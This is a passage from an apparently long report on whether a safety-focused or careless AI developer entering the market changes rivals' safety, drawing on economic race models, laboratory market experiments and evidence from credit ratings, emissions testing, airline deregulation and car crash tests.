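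An appendix to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* covers the case where another developer enters or could enter. The travel agencies then have a better alternative, so the first developer has to lower its fee, but its safety investment stays the same. Entry has a harsher effect in the undercutting example because buyers there ignore safety. The travel agencies count the likely cost of accidents when they compare models, so a model with a lower fee and more accidents may not be cheaper for them. The developer still has to recover its costs. If the entrant promises the same amount of safety work and fees are flat subscriptions, a developer that receives half of each saving needs more than two customers to make a profit.

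This result covers everyday errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful, so the agencies don't have to choose between fewer accidents and fewer refusals.

### Why rivals may choose to stay less safe

The examples so far treat all buyers as alike. Real buyers value safety differently, which gives a rival a reason not to copy a safer entrant. Economists call products vertically differentiated when everyone would choose the better one at the same price, but some people would pay more for it than others. Avner Shaked and John Sutton published a classic model of markets for such products in 1982. In it, companies choose their quality first and then compete on price. Two companies with the same quality would have to compete on price alone, which would wipe out their profits, so they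 choose different qualities.

Suppose two equally efficient companies have a basic cost of 10 per unit, and safety work adds another 3. Buyers would pay between 0 and 6 extra for that work, spread evenly across that range. If only one company does the work, the safer model sells for 16 and the less safe one for 13. Each company gets half of the buyers and earns 3 per unit. If both did the safety work, competition would push their prices down to their cost of 13, and neither would make a profit. The second company therefore does better by staying less safe. In this example it would stay less safe even if the safety work were free, because it could still keep a third of the buyers and earn 2 on each sale.

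The model therefore predicts a market with one safe seller and one less safe seller, rather than a higher standard for all. A safer entrant still helps somewhat, since half of the buyers now use a safer AI system and ordinary accidents become less common. It reduces deliberate misuse much less, because someone who wants help with an attack can go to the less safe company.

A law requiring the safety work would also hurt both companies, including the one that already does it, because it would remove the difference that lets them charge more. The prediction is weaker if customers find it hard to switch, or if the two AI models differ in other ways, such as how well they write code, because a company can then match its rival's safety without losing all its profit. This kind of economic model also leaves out Amodei's other channels, such as recruitment, which could push the less safe company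 to improve.

### How one cautious lab affects a race

A company racing to build a far more powerful technology may care more about being first than about this year's sales. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety work, which reduces the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

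As the number of firms grows, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. If the industry's total resources are fixed, adding firms also means that AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In an account of the research by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a related argument, in which the size of the catastrophe does not deter players because the risk appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out of the decision about when to deploy.

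Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When the number of firms is below the same critical number, they also put enough of the extra resources into safety to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but above that number the risk rises. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. This counts against entry in general, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious developer can sometimes make the race safer.

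One way a company can change the outcome is by credibly committing to develop AGI more slowly and spend more on safety. Its rivals then slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A simplified race with invented figures shows why this can happen. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all the labs' combined speed, and a disaster destroys whatever the lab would have won. The table shows how much extra risk of disaster a full-speed lab would accept to go 10% faster.

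| Labs in the race | Extra risk a full-speed lab would accept |
|---|---|
| Two at full speed | 4.5% |
| Three at full speed | 6.1% |
| Two at full speed, one at a fifth of that speed | 5.0% |
| The same three, if a win by the slow lab is worth half as much to the others as their own | 4.2% |

With three labs at full speed, a lab that goes 10% faster raises its chance of winning from 33.3% to 35.5%. Its expected winnings rise by about 6.5%, so it would accept up to an extra 6.1% risk of losing everything. If one lab slows to a fifth of its former speed, each of the other two already has a 45% chance of winning. They have more to lose from a disaster and proportionally less to gain from speed, so the extra risk they would accept falls to 5.0%.

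But this describes an existing lab that becomes cautious. If a new lab that is cautious from the start joins a race between two labs, the risk the labs would accept rises from 4.5% to 5.0%. A careless newcomer would raise it to 6.1%. In this simplified race, a cautious company does more good by replacing a careless one than by entering as an additional competitor.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that "cautious public entry", meaning a government-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed, can improve outcomes in some circumstances. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. One possible reason, illustrated in the last row of the table, is that a private lab loses less to a public project that would share its results, so it has less reason to hurry. In the example, the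 risk the lab would accept falls to 4.2%, lower than before the newcomer arrived.

### Whether a private company can do the same

A private, for-profit company is less suited to this role than a public project. If it wins, it will want to keep the customers and revenue, so its rivals lose almost as much as they would to anyone else. They still benefit if the winner is careful, because they are less likely to suffer a catastrophe, but how much this slows them depends on how seriously they take the danger.

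The company's caution must also be credible. A government can write safety into a public project's legal mandate, although a later government can change it. A private company can usually revise its own policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to apply certain safeguards regardless of what competitors did. In Gan's model of racing labs, the labs would break a voluntary pledge to adopt the slow pace that is best for all of them, because each would gain by speeding up. Even if one lab kept its pledge, the others would slow down only part of the way to that pace.

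The effect of a safer entrant also depends on where its resources come from. The industry could have less to spend on speed if the entrant attracts investors, chips and researchers that less careful labs would otherwise have had. New money adds to the industry's total, and a profit-seeking entrant has to spend enough of it on capability to stay competitive. A public project that has to build AGI itself faces the same problem, but it doesn't need to sell a leading model every year to survive.

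Private companies may have more influence through the law. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A careful entrant that argued for such rules would not have to rely on rivals following its example. But in the split market described above, a law requiring every company to match the safer one would remove its advantage. Whether a safety-minded company supports regulation may therefore depend on whether it sees itself mainly as selling a premium product or as competing in a dangerous race.

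### When helping the safer competitor backfires

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask which competitor someone should help in order to make a race safer. The help takes the form of cheaper computing power, which a government or a cloud company could provide. Each competitor buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, according to two production functions:

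- Performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β
- Safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with it. The exponent θ measures the trade-off between capability and safety. When it is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a competitor doubles its spending on both. Its safety rises by 41% if θ is 0, stays the same if θ is 1, and falls by 29% if θ is 2. This is why cheaper computing power for everyone can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

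A competitor's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Its safety level gives the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so a level of 3 means odds of three to one, or 75%. In the main version of the model, any competitor can cause a disaster, so two competitors at 75% together have a 56% chance of avoiding one. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner receives the prize. If there is one, nobody receives it and every competitor bears a cost. Jensen and colleagues calculated the equilibria by computer and tested their claims on a range of cases rather than proving them mathematically.

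In this model, a competitor is safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve (a low value of A). When one competitor is much more safety-conscious than the other, helping it makes the race safer than giving its rival the same help, but only if the loser cannot cause a disaster. When the difference is smaller, helping the more safety-conscious competitor often makes the race more dangerous.

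Jensen and colleagues explain how helping the more careful competitor can backfire when competitors disagree about how bad a disaster would be. The less worried competitor is more sensitive to competition, so it cuts safety to keep up when its careful rival gets stronger. The careful competitor may not be able to make up for this with its own safety work. Helping the less worried competitor can be better, because its lead gives it room to spend more on safety, and the careful competitor is less willing to cut corners when it falls behind.

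Suppose the careful company has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster and the careless one has a 75% chance. If either can cause a disaster, the chance that both avoid one is 67.5%. Help raises the careful company's chance to 95%, but the careless one cuts corners and falls to 65%, so the combined chance drops to about 62%. But if only the winner can cause a disaster, and the careful company's chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, the chance of avoiding one rises from 82.5% to 86%, even though the careless company has become more dangerous.

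The case for a safer entrant is therefore stronger if the main danger comes from whichever company first builds an extremely powerful system than if a company in third place can also cause a catastrophe, for example by releasing a model that helps someone build a weapon.

Jensen and colleagues find that a very large subsidy can put one competitor so far ahead that the others can hardly compete, which lets it concentrate on safety. A large enough subsidy can make the chance of avoiding disaster as high as one likes. Smaller subsidies don't reliably have this effect. When the trade-off between safety and performance is moderately steep, helping the more productive competitor is better than helping the less productive one, because closing the gap between them encourages both to cut corners. This counts against the argument that a careful newcomer should catch up with the frontier, since catching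 up closes the gap.

However, the model has no entry or exit. It shows what happens when an existing competitor gets stronger, but a new company also adds another possible source of disaster and may eventually drive a careless company out of the market. All the competitors in the model also want to win, and they value safety because they would lose the prize and more in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that a competitor who cared only about safety would behave differently.

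### When two profit-seeking firms both pause

Rivals may slow down even if none of them puts safety ahead of profit. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down, pause or resume their research at any time. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could not start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

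Both firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high, when racing is no longer an equilibrium. At levels in between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. When they pace themselves, a firm that is behind continues until it catches up, while the leader goes as far beyond the safety research as it finds worthwhile and then waits.

Suppose two evenly matched firms would each see profits grow by 4% a year if both raced and by 2% if both paced themselves to safety research. If racing also brings a constant risk of disaster of more than 2% a year, that risk outweighs the 2 percentage points of extra growth, and both firms do better by pacing. But if the risk is only slightly above 2%, each may still race if it expects the other to.

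Neither firm in this model is safety-differentiated, but the results suggest how such a firm could help. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, so a company that published useful safety methods could help even if it sold little. However, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Openness about unreleased models would also help, because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break a mutual pause.

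## Experiments on how competitors and buyers respond to unsafe rivals

Economic models assume how companies and buyers behave and work out what follows. In laboratory experiments, researchers pay people to act as companies or customers and observe what they do. These experiments are as simplified as the models, but they can show whether people copy a careless rival and whether they will give up money to spare a stranger harm.

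### A race between two players

The most direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each to represent a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points within the round. Players earned 1 point each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest at the end won 100 points,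 or 50 each if they tied.

Players who chose unsafe development and then won or tied the race risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player who chose unsafe in six of nine rounds under the 60% cap faced a 40% risk.

The table shows what players would earn on average if they never changed course, using Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

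| Cap on the risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Safe player against an unsafe one | Unsafe player against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Under the 60% cap, a player facing a safe rival earns more by being safe too (59 points against 49), and a player facing an unsafe rival earns more by being unsafe (27 against 5). Under the 90% cap, a player also earns more by matching the rival, though only slightly more when the rival is unsafe. Under the 10% cap, a player earns more by being unsafe whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones.

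### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the results supported neither. They expected players under the 90% cap to be safer than players under the 60% cap, but both groups chose unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

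The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing how people behaved in the first two groups. Players under this cap chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the groups differed in other ways too. About 69% of the players under the 10% cap came from South Africa, against 23% under the 60% cap. The difference is not significant in regressions that account for nationality.

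The more interesting results come from exploratory analyses, which Fernández Domingos and Han chose after the planned tests had failed. These cover 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Most clearly, players responded to what their rival had just done. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one. A player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after a safe move would therefore have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. Players were also more likely to switch from unsafe to safe when their rival had just chosen safe.

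The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but the effect is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

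### Why the result fits both claims

If people tend to copy their rivals, a low-safety entrant makes the incumbent less careful and a safety-differentiated entrant makes it more careful, so the same pattern in the data supports both claims about entry. It doesn't show which effect is larger, because every player had a rival who had just been either safe or unsafe. An experiment would also need players who had no rival, or who could not see the rival's choice, to show whether careless rivals make people less careful, careful rivals make them more careful, or both.

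Copying also depends on who starts. Fernández Domingos and Han built a simulation in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Under the 10% cap, players who are always unsafe take over. Under the 60% cap, the winners open with an unsafe move and then copy their rival. Under the 90% cap, they open with a safe move and then copy. Players who are always safe never do well. A rival can beat them by choosing unsafe once and safe from then on. This wins the race by half a step and, in a nine-round race under the 60% cap, carries a risk of less than 7%.

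This is discouraging for a developer that hopes to lead by example while its rivals do as they like. But the simulation fits the data best when earnings have only a weak influence on which strategies spread, so it explains the players' behaviour only loosely. Careful copiers also succeed under the 90% cap partly because of an odd rule that only a winner can suffer a setback. They stay half a step behind an unsafe rival, so they avoid that risk.

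Exploratory results deserve less weight because researchers who search their data after a planned test fails can look at many patterns, and some will seem significant by chance. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a regression to test the effect of risk preferences. In it, the estimated influence of the rival's last move is less than half as large as in the comparable exploratory regression and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The direction of influence is also uncertain, since a rival may have turned unsafe because of something the player did earlier, and they warn against interpreting the result as causal. A computer-controlled rival that moved at random would give a cleaner test.

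In any case, the experiment differs greatly from the AI industry. The prize for winning was £2, and a participant's total bonus was capped at £5. Players saw their exact risk on the screen, while AI developers' estimates of their own risk differ by orders of magnitude. Both players started at the same time and from the same position, so neither entered a market that the other already led. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from AI would fall on other people.

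### Races between language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to races with up to five players. Adding a player resembles entry more closely than anything in the two-player version does. The effect of adding players varied by model, and unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the size of the group.

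Even a consistent effect would have been hard to interpret. Pham and colleagues tested whether the models understood the game and found that a model could recite the rules yet lose track of the race or miscalculate the expected payoffs. Some choices changed when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic, even though the rules stayed the same. These races provide little evidence about how a company's managers would respond to a new competitor.

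### Markets in which a bystander is harmed

The race leaves out harm to third parties. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) studied such harm in small experimental markets in Switzerland and China. An earlier version with the same title (Bartling and Weber, 2013) describes the Swiss markets in detail.

Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, and ran for 24 rounds. In every round, each seller offered one product and chose its price and its type, harmless or harmful. Both types were worth 50 points to a buyer. The harmless type cost 10 points to make. The harmful type cost nothing to make, but each sale took 60 points from a bystander. Buyers came to the market one at a time, in random order, and saw the price and type of each remaining product. Sellers could not build a reputation, because buyers could not recognise them from one round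 to the next.

This experiment is close to the undercutting example but uses real people. If everyone cared only about their own earnings, the harmless product would disappear and the price of the harmful one would fall to about zero.

In the Swiss markets, the harmless product instead kept 44% of sales. Its share was 50% in the first three rounds and then stayed between 42% and 46%. Its price premium rose from 2.7 points in the first six rounds to 4.8 in the last six, so by the end buyers were paying about half of the extra production cost and sellers were absorbing the rest. These sellers earned less than they could have, like the conscientious incumbent in the undercutting example.

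Careless sellers therefore did not set the standard for the whole market, but careful sellers did not lead them to improve either. The market stayed divided, much as the theory of vertically differentiated products predicts, but probably more because sellers differed in conscience than because they were avoiding a price war.

The harmful product was significantly more common in China than in Switzerland, so the Swiss figure is a poor guide to what customers elsewhere would do.

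### More sellers and less information

Bartling and Weber also ran markets with eight sellers instead of six, still with only five buyers. Prices fell, but the harmless product's market share was 54%, not significantly different from the 44% with six sellers, and its price premium was slightly larger.

This is the most relevant result from these markets to the question of entry, and it counts against the idea that more competition by itself erodes safety. But Bartling and Weber compared only six markets with seven others, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The extra sellers were also present from the start and could be as careful as anyone else. None of these markets included a low-safety competitor that entered after the others had settled on a standard.

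Bartling and Weber suggest that lower prices left buyers with more to spend on avoiding harm to the bystander. In a separate experiment by Bartling, Valero and Weber, raising buyers' incomes increased the share of responsible purchases, which fits this explanation. An entrant that makes AI cheaper might in the same way make customers more willing to pay for safety, provided they care about the people at risk and know which product protects them.

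In another version of the market, buyers at first saw only prices and had to click a button to learn which products were harmful. They clicked 73% of the time when it was free and 42% of the time when it cost 1 point. The harmless product's share was about 40% in both cases, only slightly lower than when all buyers were shown which products were harmful. Buyers who didn't click usually bought the harmful product.

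A customer choosing an AI model cannot press a button to find out how safe it is. In the theoretical paper *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, Baland and Ferroni (2026) argue that competition can erode moral conduct when buyers have only a general impression of how moral the market is. A company then bears the full cost of behaving well but shares the credit with its competitors. The Swiss markets did not test this case, because a buyer could always find out about each product.

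The harm in these markets was also certain and fell on another participant, whereas harm from AI is often a small probability spread over many strangers. A 2019 study provides some evidence on the effect of spreading harm. It found that whether harm was concentrated or spread out only slightly affected people's willingness to pay to avoid it. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists the study as the one successful replication of *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, but Bartling led both studies, so it is not an independent check.

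### How much the result depends on the design

A 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech pointed the other way. People were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. But Bartling and Weber note that every trade in that market led to a mouse's death, so nobody could offer a harmless product at a higher price. The mouse experiment resembles a choice between selling and not selling, while a developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards is closer to a seller in the Swiss experiment. Even so, Bartling, Weber and Yao also found that buyers in their markets showed less concern for bystanders than people who made comparable choices on their own.

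To address disagreement over whether competition affects moral behaviour, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 research teams each design an experiment on the question, then ran all 45 with a total of 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation.

Results varied between designs far more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies across designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. A single experiment on a race or a market therefore cannot establish how competition affects conduct in general. The small average effect is not an estimate for AI, because about half of the teams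 measured cheating or deception, which is quite different from selling a product that harms strangers.

### Talking before trading

The share of the harmless product can also change a great deal within the same market. *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior* (Bartling, Valero and colleagues, 2024) let participants discuss the market in an online chat. The 2022 version covers 2,457 participants in 187 markets and, in markets without discussion, reproduces the earlier results, with the harmless product's share at about 50% in Switzerland and lower in China.

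When people chatted for eight minutes before learning whether they would be buyers, sellers or bystanders, the harmless product's share of sales rose by about 50 percentage points in both countries, and it made up almost all sales in Switzerland. Leaving bystanders out of the chat made little difference, and chatting still raised the share when it came after several rounds of trading. In questionnaires, people were more convinced after chatting that others cared about responsible trading and would act on it, which may explain the effect.

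This gives some support to Amodei's view that a company can change its rivals' conduct by changing what the industry expects, without taking their customers. However, in one version of the experiment, people could skip the discussion or leave it early. Many still took part, but they heard fewer arguments for responsible trading, and the harmless product did no better than with no discussion. AI developers can likewise stay out of conversations about safety. The University of Zurich's *Public Discourse Promotes Socially Responsible Behavior* (2024) adds that the experiments left out differences in nationality and income among traders, which may make shared expectations harder to sustain. Companies also have far more money at stake than the participants did.

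### What AI users would pay to protect themselves

Few experiments have people choose between actual kinds of AI service. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, included one in a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, and could also choose neither. The plans differed in price, in whether people at the company might read the user's conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimated what each protection was worth to respondents from how often they accepted a higher price for it.

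Respondents placed the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations, and they would pay more when the task was sensitive. This suggests some users would pay a premium for a more careful company. Zou works for a company, Profound, and the respondents were not spending real money, so they may have overstated what they would pay. The larger limitation is that privacy protects the person who pays for it. The plans did not differ in how capable the model was or in how much danger it posed to anyone else, so the experiment did not measure what users would pay for a model that is safer for other people but less useful to them.

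## What entry did to safety and quality in other industries

Laboratory markets last an hour or two and pay participants a few pounds. Economists have also studied real industries where competition grew or where buyers could suddenly see how safe a product was.

### Credit ratings as Fitch grew

A credit rating grades how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company usually pays the agency for its rating and wants a high one, while investors, who use the rating for free, want it to be accurate. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business in the United States. Between 1997 and 2007, a competitor, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth to about a third.

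Fitch's share grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to examine how the two incumbents responded between 1995 and 2006. They adjusted for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the incumbents' grades averaged 0.19 of a step higher, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step, such as from A− to A. When they compared each company only with itself over time and adjusted for its finances, the figure fell to about one in nine and was only weakly significant.

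The inflated grades were also worse at separating safe borrowers from risky ones. In one calculation, in industries where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, and Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's profits or borrowing. This suggests that Fitch didn't just grow fastest where defaults were hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation, based on Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation, is that competition reduced the future profits an agency would lose by being careless. Investors also learn slowly whether a rating was right, because defaults are rare and agencies rate many bonds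 ten or twenty years before they fall due.

Fitch was founded in 1913 and rated the same bonds only 0.2 of a step higher than the incumbents did. If Becker and Milbourn are right, incumbents can lower their standards in response to a respectable competitor that is only slightly more lenient.

Competition has had the opposite effect in neighbouring markets. Becker and Milbourn cite a finding by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips that insurers' ratings became more informative after S&P entered a market with a single incumbent. They also cite evidence that competition improves the work of stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly and quickly find out whether they were right. In the market for rating government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* presents evidence that the smaller agency DBRS was relatively lenient as it sought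 business, but that regulatory pressure weakened the temptation to inflate grades.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. Because the state fixes the price, garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by illegally passing cars that should fail. They have a strong motive, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a garage that lost a driver also lost that driver's repair business.

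*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjustment for the area and each car's model, age and mileage. About 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor turned just over 1% of failures into passes. The first competitor had a larger effect than later ones.

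Two comparisons suggest that cheating explains much of this. First, stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Second, a change in the testing rules made cheating harder on newer cars. A mechanic can cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which take some driving to complete. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

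Bennett and colleagues' estimates only partly support their conclusion that new stations led a race to the bottom. With each extra competitor nearby, the pass rate rose by about 0.29 percentage points at stations in their first year and by 0.07 at established ones. But with no competitors nearby, the pass rate at new stations was almost a full percentage point lower. By these estimates, a new station was stricter than an established one unless it had at least five competitors nearby, and the average station had 1.6. The study compares places with more and fewer stations, so it does not show that established stations changed their conduct after a lenient one opened nearby.

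The state enforced its rules, but evidently not enough to stop the cheating. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

### Airlines founded after 1978

When the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, many new companies entered, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to set and enforce safety rules. Researchers have since compared the new airlines' safety records with those of established ones. *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989) examines passenger deaths, and *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviews that work alongside studies that reached other conclusions. *Aviation Safety* (1996), by Congress's auditor, GAO, examines airlines in their first five years, and *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) compares jet airlines.

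| Period and measure | New airlines | Established airlines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–86, a passenger's risk of death per flight | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 11.8 million | Barnett and Higgins, as reported by Rose |
| 1990–94, accidents per 100,000 departures | 0.60 | 0.36 | GAO |
| 1990–94, incidents per 100,000 departures | 8.1 | 5.4 | GAO |
| 1991–95, accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures | 7.59 | 5.05 | Savage |

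The new airlines' poor record in the first row rests on very few crashes. Only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, and each of the three had one fatal accident. GAO's accident rate for new airlines is based on just 13 accidents. Studies of all accidents, most of which kill nobody, generally found that new airlines did no worse than established ones. Rose cites a study by Evans in which new airlines had less than half the accident rate of established ones, other things being equal, perhaps because regulators watched the new airlines more closely.

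Incidents are more common than accidents and so give a more reliable comparison. As a group, the new airlines had a higher incident rate than established ones, although about half had no incidents. The FAA also began enforcement actions against new airlines at twice the rate for established ones. Among small commuter airlines, the incident rate was close to the established airlines' average in the first year and twice that average by the third. FAA officials suggested to GAO that fleets had grown faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. Rose also found that airlines with more operating experience had fewer fatal accidents and incidents. Inexperience may therefore explain more of the difference than a decision to save money on safety.

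ValuJet is the best-known example. It began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. Through 1994 its incident rate was 40% above the average for new large airlines, yet the FAA inspected it about a third as often. In May 1996 one of its aircraft crashed, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA's own review then recommended closer surveillance of every new airline for at least five years. Jagadeesan and colleagues' model has the opposite arrangement, with a newcomer to the AI market benefiting from lighter scrutiny.

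The established airlines' own record matters more for the claim that a careless entrant lowers everyone's standards. A passenger's risk of death on US domestic jet flights averaged 1 in 2.5 million across all airlines in 1971–78. On established airlines, it then fell to 1 in 11.8 million while they faced riskier newcomers. Rose found that the industry's accident rate continued its earlier downward trend after deregulation. Savage, with data up to 1996, found that accidents per departure had levelled off since about 1980, but doubted that deregulation was to blame, because safety technology had hardly changed. Savage roughly estimated that the new jet airlines' poorer record meant 1.3 extra deaths a year.

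Financial pressure could still have made airlines somewhat less safe. In Rose's data for 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986, a profit margin 5 percentage points higher was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal accidents the following year. The link was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines and may not hold for the largest. Savage adds that three quarters of these data come from before deregulation.

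Customers probably did little to keep the established airlines safe. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided the aircraft for the first two weeks. Bookings recovered to within 10% of their earlier level in eight weeks. Regulation is a more plausible explanation for the airlines' safety. When the FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines in 1978, their passenger death rate fell by more than half over the following years, although Savage gives most of the credit to larger aircraft with better engines.

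### Crash tests and Volvo

In the car industry, safety improved because of better information, not a new competitor. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began publishing crash-test ratings in 1995. The first test drove the front of a car into a barrier that covered 40% of its width. Fewer than 20% of vehicles did well at first, according to Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference*. By 2012, nearly all vehicles earned the top rating of "good", according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

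IIHS then added a harder test, in which the barrier covers only 25% of the car's width. Carmakers responded with stronger passenger compartments, reinforced footwells and changes to airbags and belts. They also reacted quickly when IIHS toughened its automatic braking test in 2024. WardsAuto (2025) reports that at first fewer than a third of the SUVs tested could make a crash less severe, but within a year 22 of 30 vehicles earned one of the two highest ratings.

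The ratings also reflect outcomes in real crashes. In head-on crashes between similar vehicles, drivers of cars that did well in the original test have a 46% lower risk of death than drivers of cars that did poorly, according to *About our tests*, from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an organisation linked to IIHS. For the harder test, the difference in frontal crashes is 12%. These figures compare higher-rated cars with lower-rated ones, so they don't show how much of the improvement in safety the ratings caused. New laws and cheaper technology would have made cars safer anyway. But *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014) points out that buyers and carmakers would have had no reason to respond to published tests if buyers had already known how safe each car was. Carmakers redesigned their cars quickly, which suggests that buyers had lacked this information, and IIHS's *Automakers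 accelerate push to make vehicles safer* calls the ratings an important marketing tool.

IIHS's harder test at first covered only the driver's side, and some manufacturers protected that side better than the passenger's. In 2017 IIHS introduced a passenger-side version, which Safe Home Alabama describes as a way to encourage equal protection for front-seat passengers. Even when a rating succeeds, safer cars spread slowly because people keep old ones. HLDI found that 23 years after the first test began, 64% of registered vehicles had a good rating in it.

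Volvo is the closest match in this industry to a safety-differentiated company, though it was an established carmaker, not an entrant. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959, and the company let other carmakers use the patent. From 1968, American law required lap and shoulder belts in the front outer seats of most new cars. The open patent and the law helped the design spread, and neither depended on rivals losing customers to Volvo.

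Volvo's reputation did much less to change how rivals built the rest of the car. When IIHS published the first results of its harder test in August 2012, the Volvo S60 was one of only two models to earn the top rating. Volvo had been marketing its cars as safe for decades by then, but rivals still had not protected drivers against this type of crash. They redesigned their cars once a published test let buyers compare them. This case is weaker evidence than the other three because it is a historical account without a measured effect. It suggests that a company's own bad test result puts more pressure on it to improve than a competitor's general reputation for safety.

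### The same four questions for AI

The table compares these industries with frontier AI on four points that should affect whether entry lowers or raises safety.

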